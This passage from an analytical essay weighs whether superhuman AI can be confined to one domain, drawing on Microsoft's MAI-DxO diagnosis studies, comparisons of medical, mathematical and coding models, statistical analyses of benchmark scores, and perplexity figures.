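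The orchestrator had a much larger effect on costs. It cut o3's spending by 40% without a budget and by almost 70% with one, at no loss of accuracy. These savings would matter a lot to a hospital, and they also reflect better medical judgement, since knowing which tests to skip is part of a doctor's skill.

These shares would differ for another model. Across the models Nori and colleagues tried, the orchestrator raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, and it helped the weaker ones most. They suggest that it gives weak models a structure for medical reasoning that they can't produce on their own. Strong models already produce much of that structure unaided, so an orchestrator of this kind will probably improve accuracy less as models get better.

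Changing the model made a far larger difference. With the same short prompt, o3 scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Even GPT-4o, which OpenAI built for general use, scored higher than the most accurate physician, who got 41%.

### The October 2026 study

*Science* published a new version of the study on 22 October 2026, with better-equipped physicians and a second set of cases. According to 字母榜's Chinese-language account, *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed about 83% of the 304 journal cases correctly. Physicians scored about 22% without reference material and about 36% with it. Access to references therefore narrowed the gap found in the 2025 study, but most of it remained.

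This time the main underlying model was OpenAI's GPT-5. It scored 78.9% on its own, at an average cost of $8,409, and 83.2% with the orchestrator, at $5,430. The physicians who could use references spent less, $4,725, but a version of MAI-DxO with a budget scored 80.9% for $2,241. GPT-5 alone beat these physicians by about 43 points and the orchestrator added 4.3, so the general model again accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the advantage.

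The researchers also tried models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, but OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The article also says that, based on the study's data, diagnostic ability rose largely because the base models were stronger, and the orchestrator amplified the gain. Yesil (2026), a physician and clinical biochemist, reaches the same view in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*.

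GPT-5 alone scored almost exactly what the older o3 alone had scored in 2025, which doesn't fit that account so well. Details of the test may have changed between the two studies, which would make the figures hard to compare. Both models may also have been close to the highest possible score on this benchmark, given its invented test results and strict judge. The evidence that the base model matters is therefore the wide gap between weak and strong models, not a steady rise with every release.

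The second set of cases came from hospital records of 325 emergency patients and was meant to be closer to ordinary practice. On these cases, MAI-DxO scored about 80% and physicians about 47%. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that the orchestrator itself added only limited gains in emergency cases. That makes sense if its main benefit is to stop a model from settling too early on the wrong answer, which is a bigger danger in a medical puzzle than in a typical emergency.

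### Whether the system is superhuman

Neither study shows that MAI-DxO is better than the best human experts. As IT之家 points out, specialists or teams from several departments usually handle cases as difficult as the journal's, and none took part. A primary care doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, but the doctors in the benchmark couldn't make referrals. Nori and colleagues chose generalists because the cases range over all of medicine, and they ask whether an AI with such range should be compared with one doctor or a hospital team. A team would be the right comparison for a claim that the system is "superhuman". An 83% score might still beat a good team, but no one has tested this.

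The 2025 cases also included no patients who were healthy or had only a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure how often MAI-DxO finds a disease that isn't there. A system that always suspected a rare disease would lose few points. Both studies used case files instead of real patients, who forget things, get tired and may lie. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

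A hospital study should answer some of this. 字母榜 reports that Microsoft has arranged with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston for emergency patients to talk to the system directly, and that researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. They want to know whether it can help decide who needs care first. There were no clinical results by late October 2026.

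### What the orchestrator leaves in place

MAI-DxO is narrow in use. The procedure accepts only questions for the patient, orders for tests and a diagnosis, so a doctor who asked the panel for the password program would not get it. But Nori and colleagues say that MAI-DxO "does not update model weights" and relies on prompting and orchestration, so GPT-5 is as able to write that program when it is playing Dr. Hypothesis as when it is helping a software company.

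Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench* that the benchmark's public release keeps the gatekeeper and judge fixed while users choose the model to test. The default is GPT-5. To run the benchmark, a user enters an access key for OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests to many companies' models. The user could use the same key to ask GPT-5 for the password program without involving any medical software.

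King and Nori write that the orchestrator "sits above underlying language models", and they count its ability to work with any of them as an advantage. Hospitals would not have to rebuild their systems each time a better model came out. But replacing the model also changes the system's hidden abilities in programming or persuasion, even though its medical procedure looks the same. A safety test of the old combination would therefore be weak evidence about the safety of the new one.

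Nori and colleagues at Microsoft also attribute the high scores to breadth, crediting the models' "polymathic ability to reason across specialties", which no single doctor can match. In principle, a model could have all of that breadth within medicine and still be unable to program. But the cases often depend on facts from outside medicine. 字母榜 describes a man with weak legs and bleeding gums who had scurvy. MAI-DxO worked this out from his stomach surgery and the fact that he ate little fruit, while GPT-5 on its own pursued a nerve disorder. A model trained only on medical texts would probably have encountered that clue, since medical textbooks cover scurvy, but it is less certain that it would have encountered the one about the sanitiser.

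None of this is strong evidence against separability, because Microsoft did not try to build a model without other abilities. It used the best models it could get, which were general. All fifteen models in the 2025 comparison were also general, so the study does not show how a purely medical model would have done. Researchers could use the same orchestrator, cases and judge to test a model trained on medicine and as little else as possible. If that model matched GPT-5 on the benchmark but failed badly at programming, Suleyman's case would be much stronger.

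The two studies establish that Microsoft's leading example of progress towards medical superintelligence is not yet a domain-specific model. They also show an incentive to rely on general models, because the simplest way to improve MAI-DxO has been to wait for a stronger one. The medical project therefore benefits from the kind of development that Suleyman's essay describes as hard to contain. OpenAI made the models behind the best results and has to secure them whether or not any hospital uses MAI-DxO.

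### What Microsoft is building now

Microsoft has since begun to reduce its dependence on OpenAI, but its replacements are general too. MAI-Base-2, from October 2026, is a foundation model, and the company plans to tune general models for particular industries. On the page with its medical announcement, Microsoft AI lists its latest models as one for reasoning, one for code and others for speech, transcription and images. Several of these have narrow uses, and the transcription model would be of little use for anything else, but none is a medical model. Microsoft advertises the reasoning model partly by its results on a software engineering test.

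Tuning a general model for medicine changes the model's weights, which MAI-DxO does not do. Tuning might improve the model's diagnoses more than prompting can, but a company selling to hospitals has no commercial reason to make sure that the tuning also weakens the model's other abilities.

Microsoft's medical work is also moving closer to patients. The company has a partnership with the Mayo Clinic, which Yesil names alongside Beth Israel as a site for real-world trials. 字母榜 reports that Microsoft has brought its medical researchers and product teams together in Microsoft AI, including the team behind Dragon Copilot, an assistant that over 100,000 clinicians use for notes and letters. These steps give Microsoft medical data, expertise and customers and make its products more specialised, but the underlying models remain just as general.

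Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct takes a different approach to safety by setting rules for how models behave. Such rules are most useful for a model that could do harm and must refrain from it. A chess engine needs no rule against helping someone break into a computer, because it lacks the ability. By writing the code, Microsoft has in effect planned for models with broad abilities, whose safety will depend on whether they follow the rules and whether people can check that they do.

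Microsoft can reasonably reply that a model's unused ability to write code does not harm a patient. A model needs some way to act to cause harm, and MAI-DxO can do little more than ask questions, suggest tests and name diseases. In a hospital, a doctor can decide whether to follow its suggestions. King and Nori argue that an orchestrator also makes the process easier to audit, since it handles each step systematically. A hospital could record every question and test, set a spending limit and disconnect the system from everything except the patient's file. Many institutions already manage capable people this way. A bank can employ cashiers who are capable of fraud because it limits what each of them can do and counts the money.

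That reply is largely convincing for a diagnostic adviser with today's abilities. But it is an argument for restricting use and autonomy, not for specialised ability, and it would apply equally well to a general model that gave legal advice.

The restrictions may also be hard to keep. According to 字母榜, Microsoft's plans for medical superintelligence go beyond diagnosis. Microsoft wants future systems to help choose treatments, adjust their advice as the patient's condition changes, and account for the patient's wishes and the available care. It hopes they will outperform the strongest clinical teams. If such a system were right more often than the doctors who supervise it, waiting for their approval would delay treatment and sometimes lead to deaths, so a hospital would have a strong reason to let it act on its own.

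## The record of specialist and general systems

MAI-DxO relies on a general model, and most leading systems in medicine, mathematics and programming are now general models or adaptations of them. The best chess engines and protein-structure programs are still separate systems. The word "specialist" can refer to either a network trained from random weights on one domain's data, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, or a general model tuned for one domain. A tuned model starts with the general model's abilities, so its success is weak evidence that superhuman skill in one domain can exist without those other abilities.

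### Medicine

In early 2023, there was still a good case for small specialist models. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared two ways a hospital could automate tasks on medical text. The hospital could pretrain a small model on clinical notes and fine-tune it for the task, or prompt a large general model with instructions and a few examples. The small models, with 345 million weights, did substantially better than every prompted model, even when they were fine-tuned on limited labelled data. Clinical pretraining also allowed small models to match or beat much larger models trained on general text.

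General models soon outscored specialist ones on exam questions. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a version of the general PaLM 2 model fine-tuned on medical questions, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a test in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In November 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reached 90.2% with GPT-4 without changing its weights, which meant 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. For each question, their software found the five most similar questions in MedQA's training set and put them in the prompt, each with reasoning that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 then answered the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the software took the most frequent answer.

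Both systems were general models, and both used medical examples, one in its training and the other in its prompt, so that result is weak evidence against specialists.

Researchers have since disagreed about whether medical tuning helps at all. In 2024 Daniel Jeong and colleagues compared medical models with the general models they were built from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical version was better in about 12% of comparisons, worse in 38% and statistically tied in the rest. But *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reports that on reasoning tasks, medical versions of Llama 2, a general model from Meta, outscored the original at all three sizes tested. The choice of prompts may explain some of the disagreement, since a prompt that suits the medical model makes the general model look worse than it is.

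More recent evidence is more favorable to tuning. In *Medmarks* (2026), a large set of medical tests, tuned models outperformed their general counterparts on most datasets. Baichuan M3, a Chinese medical model, scored 0.57 on open-ended tasks, against 0.52 for the general model Qwen3. The comparison leaves out many older medical models because they and their base models were badly out of date. A company that sells a tuned model therefore has to keep getting newer base models from the developers of general models.

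A medical model can also beat its own base model much more easily than it can beat the best general model. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic*, GPT-4 outperformed every other language model tested, including the medical ones. A few months later, *Med42-v2* (2024) reported that a medical version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights outscored GPT-4 on all the medical benchmarks it used. But *BRIDGE* (2025) tested 95 models on text from real clinical practice and found no advantage for the medical models as a group. The best medical model on average across specialties was MedGemma, Google's medical adaptation of its general Gemma model, which ranked 14th.

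MedGemma also did well in *HIVMedQA* (2025), a test of advice on treating HIV, often ranking second. The other medical models tested did no better than general ones. *HIVMedQA* suggests that training heavily on biomedical papers or clinical notes may weaken the broad command of language a model needs for ambiguous cases. Model size is another possible reason. Companies usually keep the weights of the strongest general models private, so outsiders have to tune weaker ones. *Medmarks* predicts that medical tuning of the best general models would raise scores further. If so, the best medical model would be a general model with specialist training added at the end.

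Doctors mostly use finished products, which may add searches, references and their own tuning to a model. OpenEvidence is one that American physicians ask more than a million questions a day. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared it with three general models, all of which could search the web. They used 620 questions that physicians had really sent to OpenEvidence. Practising physicians, 149 in all, each saw pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty and judged which was better. For each system, the main measure was

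win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7% | +29.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5% | −13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1% | +3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1% | −19.4% |

On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in about 15%, and rated the two equal in the other 40%.

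An earlier study, *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, reached the opposite conclusion. According to *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), three general models in that study beat two clinical tools on medical knowledge, agreement with clinicians and clinicians' real questions. Feng and colleagues point to differences in method. The earlier study had twelve graders at one institution, who scored each answer separately against a rubric, and it is not known whether they were matched to questions in their specialties.

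The source of the questions may matter more. The earlier study took its real questions from an institution's version of ChatGPT, and Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. In both studies, the winner was the kind of tool doctors had chosen for those questions. Feng and colleagues checked for this by repeating the test on 187 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but its win difference fell to 14.1%.

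The result also calls for caution because OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. The general models also received little special prompting, so a hospital that worked on its prompts might get better answers from them. Even so, the result holds among physicians with and without OpenEvidence accounts, and it is good evidence that a product designed for doctors can serve them better than a general chatbot.

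OpenEvidence's advantage is not evidence that its model lacks other abilities. Feng and colleagues tested the finished service, so their results can't separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. They attribute the advantage to "targeted engineering and customization" and say that general models could serve similar purposes. Doctorina, the clinical system evaluated in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, is openly a scaffold around language models, much like MAI-DxO. Even the best clinical tool on the market could therefore run on a general model.

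### Mathematics

The shift away from specialist systems is clearer in the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils, because the format stays the same, with six problems worth 42 points in total. In 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28, one point short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It combined a pretrained language model with the learning method from AlphaZero. The system tried to prove statements, Lean checked the proofs, and the system trained on those that passed. DeepMind fine-tuned its general Gemini model to translate about a million problems into formal statements, so that AlphaProof had enough to practice on. At the contest, people translated the problems, and some took the system up to three days.

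AlphaGeometry 2 was even more specialised. Belova and colleagues use it as an example of what a domain's own formal language can achieve. Its program deduces facts from a geometric diagram by fixed rules, guided by a learned model. But that model was also based on Gemini, so neither system was as separate from general AI as a chess engine is.

A year later, DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini in the Olympiad, and OpenAI tested an experimental reasoning model on the problems. Each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both models read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limit, without a human translator or a proof checker. DeepMind had given its model additional training on mathematical problems and a collection of good solutions, so its result did not come from general training alone. OpenAI said that its result came from general-purpose reinforcement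 learning rather than a method built for the Olympiad.

Aristotle, a formal specialist system from the start-up Harmonic, kept pace that year by also solving five of the six problems, with proofs in Lean. But the general models had caught up without the specialized machinery, which made it less valuable to a company already paying for a general model.

By autumn 2026, AI systems were proving well-known open conjectures, and Olympiad problems had become an easy test. A proof checked by Lean is correct regardless of what kind of system wrote it, so the proof doesn't show whether the system could also do other work, such as writing a legal brief. Finding out requires the developer's account of the training or tests of the same model in other subjects.

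### Microsoft's coding and cybersecurity models

Microsoft released two specialised models on 17 November 2026, MAI Code 2 for programming and MAI Cyber 2 Flash for finding and fixing security flaws. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 delivers 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price. MAI Cyber 2 Flash outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of finding real vulnerabilities, at less than 2% of the cost per task.

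In the second comparison, the specialist model scored only slightly higher than a larger rival that ran on half the reasoning budget. A software directory's listing, TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), gives Microsoft's figures as 92.3% and 91.5%. Microsoft's main gain from specialisation was a low price. Suleyman and Gallot's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (2026) also promoted an earlier model in the line on cost, saying that when combined with MDASH, the company's system for scanning code, it cost half as much as leading models.

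The earlier cybersecurity model, from July 2026, also provides the best evidence of how Microsoft makes its specialists. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Data Card* (2026) states that the model depends on a coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, which is based on the company's general reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. The training text, more than ten trillion tokens, included Wikipedia, news, blogs, forums and shopping sites in more than two dozen languages. Later training emphasized code, and exercises in finding and repairing security flaws followed.

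Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) describes the coding model as trained "from the ground up", which seems to conflict with the data card. The models' sizes suggest how both could be true. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* reports about a trillion weights for that model. The cybersecurity model has 137 billion, and Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) calls it a fine-tune of the coding model, so the coding model is probably the same size. That would rule out a simple tuned copy of MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft may instead have started a smaller network from random weights and given it general training on the same broad text before specialising it in code.

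If Microsoft used the same approach for the November models, only their later training was specialized. There is also little sign that Microsoft wanted them to be weak in other domains. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, describes MAI Code 2 as a "general purpose coding model" (GitHub, 2026). According to TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026), Microsoft says it has not yet tuned the coding models for fundamental science research or very long tasks. That means only that the company has not tried to bring out those abilities, and "yet" suggests that it may.

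The earlier coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, was also easy to redirect. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) explains that the company used it as the starting point for an Excel model, which matched GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks. Microsoft therefore treats a specialist as a useful base for the next specialist. However, spreadsheets are fairly close to programming, so this does not show that the coding model could have been adapted to medicine as easily.

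Microsoft confines the July cybersecurity model mostly through its terms of use, which allow only approved customers to have it, and only inside MDASH. Microsoft also trained it to avoid offensive tasks and to forget material that could help with unrelated harms such as weapons development. Its test results show how hard it is to infer ability from behaviour. The model scored zero on a benchmark of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) but 31% on another that involves attacking flawed web applications. Microsoft tested the release version, which included safety training, so the zero score might reflect refusals, inability or both.

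### Where separate specialists still lead

Chess and protein structure have been exceptions to the general trend. Chess is an exception because a few dozen symbols can record everything about a position that matters for the next move, the rules determine who has won, and a program can generate its own training data by playing itself, as AlphaZero did for 44 million games.

Protein-structure prediction has no opponent and no self-play, but it is similar in other respects. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds, so a string of letters can describe it. AlphaFold 2, the version of DeepMind's program that made the breakthrough in 2020, takes in that string together with related strings from other organisms and predicts where each atom sits. Laboratories had measured about 170,000 structures over several decades, which provided training examples and a clear score,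 the distance between predicted and measured positions. Engineers could therefore design the network around the geometry of proteins, and it needed no knowledge of English.

Some medical tasks are narrow enough for a specialist system. A program that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina takes one kind of input, and eye specialists can label thousands of photographs for it to learn from. Finding the names of diseases in a text is also narrow enough. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* reports that GPT-4 scored 71.3 on one such test, when the best published result was 90.0. The scoring penalises both missed names and false ones. A company could build a useful set of these tools without a general model.

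Clinical medicine as a whole has none of the three advantages. Its input is an open-ended conversation plus whatever the records contain. Success is hard to score, because a patient may recover despite a bad decision, and doctors can reasonably disagree about which outcome is better. A medical AI also cannot practise against itself as a chess program can, since a simulated patient responds to treatment only as accurately as its designers understand the disease. MAI-DxO's benchmark avoids the scoring problem by using published diagnoses, but it does not cover the months of care that follow.

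Specialist systems have not stayed ahead in every field where results can be clearly scored. Tests can check code and Lean can check proofs, yet general models have done extremely well in both fields. A likely reason is that general pretraining already supplies much of the knowledge, and the model can then improve through practice with automatic checks.

Even where specialist systems outperform general ones, a general AI agent with access to a computer could run Stockfish or AlphaFold and read the output, as a biologist does.

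### Unequal budgets

General models have had far more money and computing power than medical specialists, which makes the record hard to interpret. In 2022 Stanford researchers and the company MosaicML trained a language model, later named BioMedLM, from scratch on biomedical papers alone. It had 2.7 billion weights, cost about $38,000 to train and scored roughly 50% on MedQA. GPT-4, which scored 90.2% a year later, cost more than $100 million, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The 40-point gap could be due to breadth, spending or both, and we can't work out how much each contributed from these two models alone.

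The specialist systems that became superhuman had substantial resources behind them. DeepMind put large teams and thousands of specialised chips into its game-playing programs, and AlphaFold drew on decades of publicly funded laboratory work. Investors had good reason to prefer general models, which can serve many markets. The record therefore shows which approach won under those incentives, but it doesn't prove that a purely medical model would fail with the same resources. The small clinical models of 2023 suggest that narrow training can be the better use of a small budget.

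Equal funding might still not be enough, because a developer who trained only on medical text would soon run short of it. BioMedLM was trained on papers containing roughly 50 billion tokens, and its training had to go over them several times. Microsoft used more than 200 times as much text for its July cybersecurity model. Hospitals hold much more medical text, but it is private, scattered and full of personal details. A developer who can't obtain it has to generate artificial cases, probably with a general model, or add text from other subjects.

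## Statistics on whether abilities rise together

Scores for many models on many tests allow a broader comparison than the one between BioMedLM and GPT-4. They show a strong tendency for models that are unusually good at one subject, such as mathematics, to be good at others, such as programming. This fits the view that a model's abilities have a common source, but the same pattern would appear if every developer trained its models in every subject.

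### Turning a table of scores into components

Researchers begin with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each test. They then look for a few numbers per model from which they could rebuild most of the table. Here is an invented example with four models and two tests.

| Model | Medicine | Coding | Average | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 43 | 45 | +2 |
| B | 53 | 57 | 55 | −2 |
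| C | 63 | 67 | 65 | −2 |
| D | 77 | 73 | 75 | +2 |

The tilt is half the gap between the two scores. A model's medical score is its average plus its tilt, and its coding score is its average minus its tilt, so the first two columns can be calculated from the last two. But the averages range over 30 points and the tilts over only 4. The averages alone are enough to estimate every score to within 2 points.

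Principal component analysis does the same for a table of any size. Let x_ij be model i's score on test j, minus the average score on that test. The analysis looks for the weights w_j that make

Σ_i (Σ_j w_j x_ij)²

as large as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The weighted sum inside the brackets is the first component. The next component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. In the example, the first component gives the two tests equal weight, so it ranks the models by their averages. The averages account for 1,000 units of squared variation and the tilts for 32, so the first component holds 1,000/1,032 of the total, or 97%. Factor analysis, a closely related method, also allows for noise in each score.

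In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues analysed roughly a hundred public language models this way, using standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. They interpreted the three as general ability, reasoning and programming. Within each family of models, the general component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training. They called these relationships "observational scaling laws" because they had found them in existing models instead of training new ones. They could also use the components to predict how well larger models would do at more complex tasks, including acting as agents.

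The programming component probably appears partly because the table includes StarCoder and a few other model families trained mostly on code. Adding models with unusual training gives the analysis more variation to find. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, this is one of the main reasons researchers disagree about the number of factors. In 2023 one team found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another researcher found only one. The number of components therefore depends on which models are analysed as well as on the abilities behind their scores.

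### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A more recent measure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 tests into one scale, so that people can compare models that never took the same tests. In simplified form, the index assumes that

score of model m on test b ≈ σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty and α_b is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Software chooses the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

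The formula gives each model only one capability number, so the index can't show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. But if models differed widely in that way, the formula would match their scores poorly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a very good match for an earlier version with 39 tests.

Simple correlations support the same conclusion. Epoch AI compared how 17 tests rank models, on a scale where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. If the abilities were largely separate, the last two figures would be much further apart.

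When Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the index, the first component held about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, across tests as different as graduate-level science questions, software repair and text-based games. Half is well below the 80% that Ruan and colleagues found, although the two analyses used different models and tests. Even half may be too high, because many models had not taken every test and Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of the five most similar models. That method assumes that models with similar scores on some tests will have similar scores on others, which is part of what the analysis is meant to find out.

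None of the twelve most heavily weighted tests in the index covers medicine. The index is therefore good evidence that scores in science, mathematics and programming rise together, but only indirect evidence about medicine.

### What general capability leaves out

After removing the general component, Epoch AI compared the remaining components with those found in random data of the same shape, to separate real patterns from noise. Only one was large enough to be interesting, and it was borderline. It gave positive weight to tests of operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from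 OpenAI.

This is modest evidence that developers can steer abilities separately. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If all abilities depended on a single factor, that focus would have improved Claude's mathematics just as much. But the effect was small compared with the general component, and even a Claude model that lagged in mathematics was far better at it than models from a few years before. Microsoft's argument depends on a much larger imbalance, with superhuman ability in one domain and real incompetence in others.

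### Perplexity as a measure of general ability

Tests like these measure finished models, after developers have trained them for particular kinds of work. Perplexity measures how well the underlying pretrained model predicts text. Researchers often report its logarithm, log-perplexity, which is the quantity L that pretraining minimises.

The same number measures compression. A model that gives the next token a probability p can store it in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits and one with a probability of 1/2 takes one, so a model that predicts a text better can store it in a smaller file. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from this compression. In his view, the many techniques developers use to build particular skills mostly draw on what a model has already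 learned by compressing a very large amount of data. If he is right, a developer who wants a model to be better at medicine should first improve its general prediction, which will also make it better at programming.

His essay of 22 November 2026 included OpenAI's log-perplexities, a kind of figure that AI companies normally keep secret. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main ones, along with two that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman published the same day. The last column converts each log-perplexity L to a perplexity, e^L, assuming natural logarithms.

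| Pretrained model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft's MAI-1 Base | 0.878 | 2.41 |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| OpenAI's newest models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 |
| OpenAI model behind major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.14 |

The differences look small because every token counts equally, and most tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common word. A better model gains mainly on the few tokens that depend on understanding the text, such as the next step of an argument, so a small change in the average can reflect a large change in what the model can do. But nobody can predict a particular ability from the score. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that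 no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The mathematical results came at about 0.76, but that doesn't make 0.76 a threshold for mathematics, let alone for medicine.

With OpenAI's permission, Suleyman reported Microsoft's scores on OpenAI's test data. He said MAI-Base-2 was "in the same ballpark" as the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. A Microsoft medical system built on MAI-Base-2 would therefore start from nearly the same general ability as OpenAI's systems.

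### Averages over many kinds of text

A perplexity score depends on how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a 1,200-byte passage into 300 tokens, with an average log-perplexity of 1.0, and another splits it into 240 longer tokens, with an average of 1.25. Both totals are 300, so the models predict the passage equally well, though the second appears worse. Dividing the total by the number of bytes gives both models the same score, about 0.36 bits per byte. Microsoft's models use OpenAI's tokens, so the problem doesn't affect that comparison, but Suleyman suggests that other companies may need to report bits per byte.

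GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that the published figures may not correct for this. If so, some of the apparent pauses and jumps in OpenAI's progress could be artefacts of the change.

The choice of text matters more for separability. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, point out that the text used to measure perplexity is always a mixture of domains, whether or not anyone labels them, and they built a benchmark that covers 546 of them individually. An overall score is a weighted average:

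L = Σ_d w_d L_d,

where w_d is the share of the text from domain d and L_d is the model's log-perplexity there. On a test made up equally of medical notes and code, a general model that scores 0.9 on each has the same average as a medical specialist that scores 0.5 on the notes and 1.3 on the code. To show that a model is narrow, a developer would therefore have to publish its scores by domain. Even those would show only how well the model predicts each kind of text without further training.

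Critics of OpenAI's figures noted that it had measured perplexity on code, which newer models see more of in training. The choice of text makes little difference to how current models compare. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tested models on three mixtures of recent text (web, code and miscellaneous) and found that the scores correlated strongly, so a model that was better at predicting code was generally better at predicting web pages too. However, all of these models had trained on both code and web text.

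### Progress after pretraining

Pretraining can't account for all of a model's ability. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was much more capable, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from later training and from teaching models to reason at length before answering. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

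Ivanov estimated the size of this contribution for models with public weights. He collected 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights, and fitted the equation

ECI = a + b · (log-perplexity of the pretrained model) + c · (release date).

The coefficient c is the yearly improvement among models whose pretrained versions predict text equally well. It was 6.9 points, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in the index. But 19 models is a small sample, and Ivanov doubts whether the 52% estimate carries over to the strongest private models.

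Roughly half of recent progress may therefore come from outside pretraining. That half could be easier to restrict to one domain, because developers choose the examples and exercises for post-training and could, for example, choose only medical ones. Ivanov's estimate can't show whether this would work, because these developers usually post-trained their models for several domains and the index averages the results.

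The same estimate matters for Pachocki's proposal that AI companies report perplexity to one another and use it to set shared safety standards. According to Faisal, these standards would include limits that no company would cross until its ability to monitor models had caught up. If half of progress happens at a fixed perplexity, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

A limit of this kind would also cover a medical system built on a powerful general model, because the general model would exceed the limit even if the finished product were purely medical. A system trained only on medicine would stay well within the limit, even if it were superhuman at diagnosis, because it would predict OpenAI's code badly. That result is sensible if breadth is the main danger. But high perplexity doesn't prove that a model is weak. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the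 letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The statistics cover many models, but even for a single model it is hard to tell whether an ability spilled over from other training. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, is an example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes "a striking leap" in scores on many tests. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that it broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic did not release it to the general public.

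Anthropic said that the cybersecurity skill followed from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a developer can give a model a dangerous ability without training for it, by making the model better at related work. A company would then find it hard to build a superhuman programmer that was not also a superhuman hacker.

The other explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on security tasks. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, and Anthropic already had many of them from its safety tests. The results give this explanation some support. The model improved most in cybersecurity, quite a lot in software engineering and less in most other areas, as one would expect if Anthropic had concentrated on those two fields.

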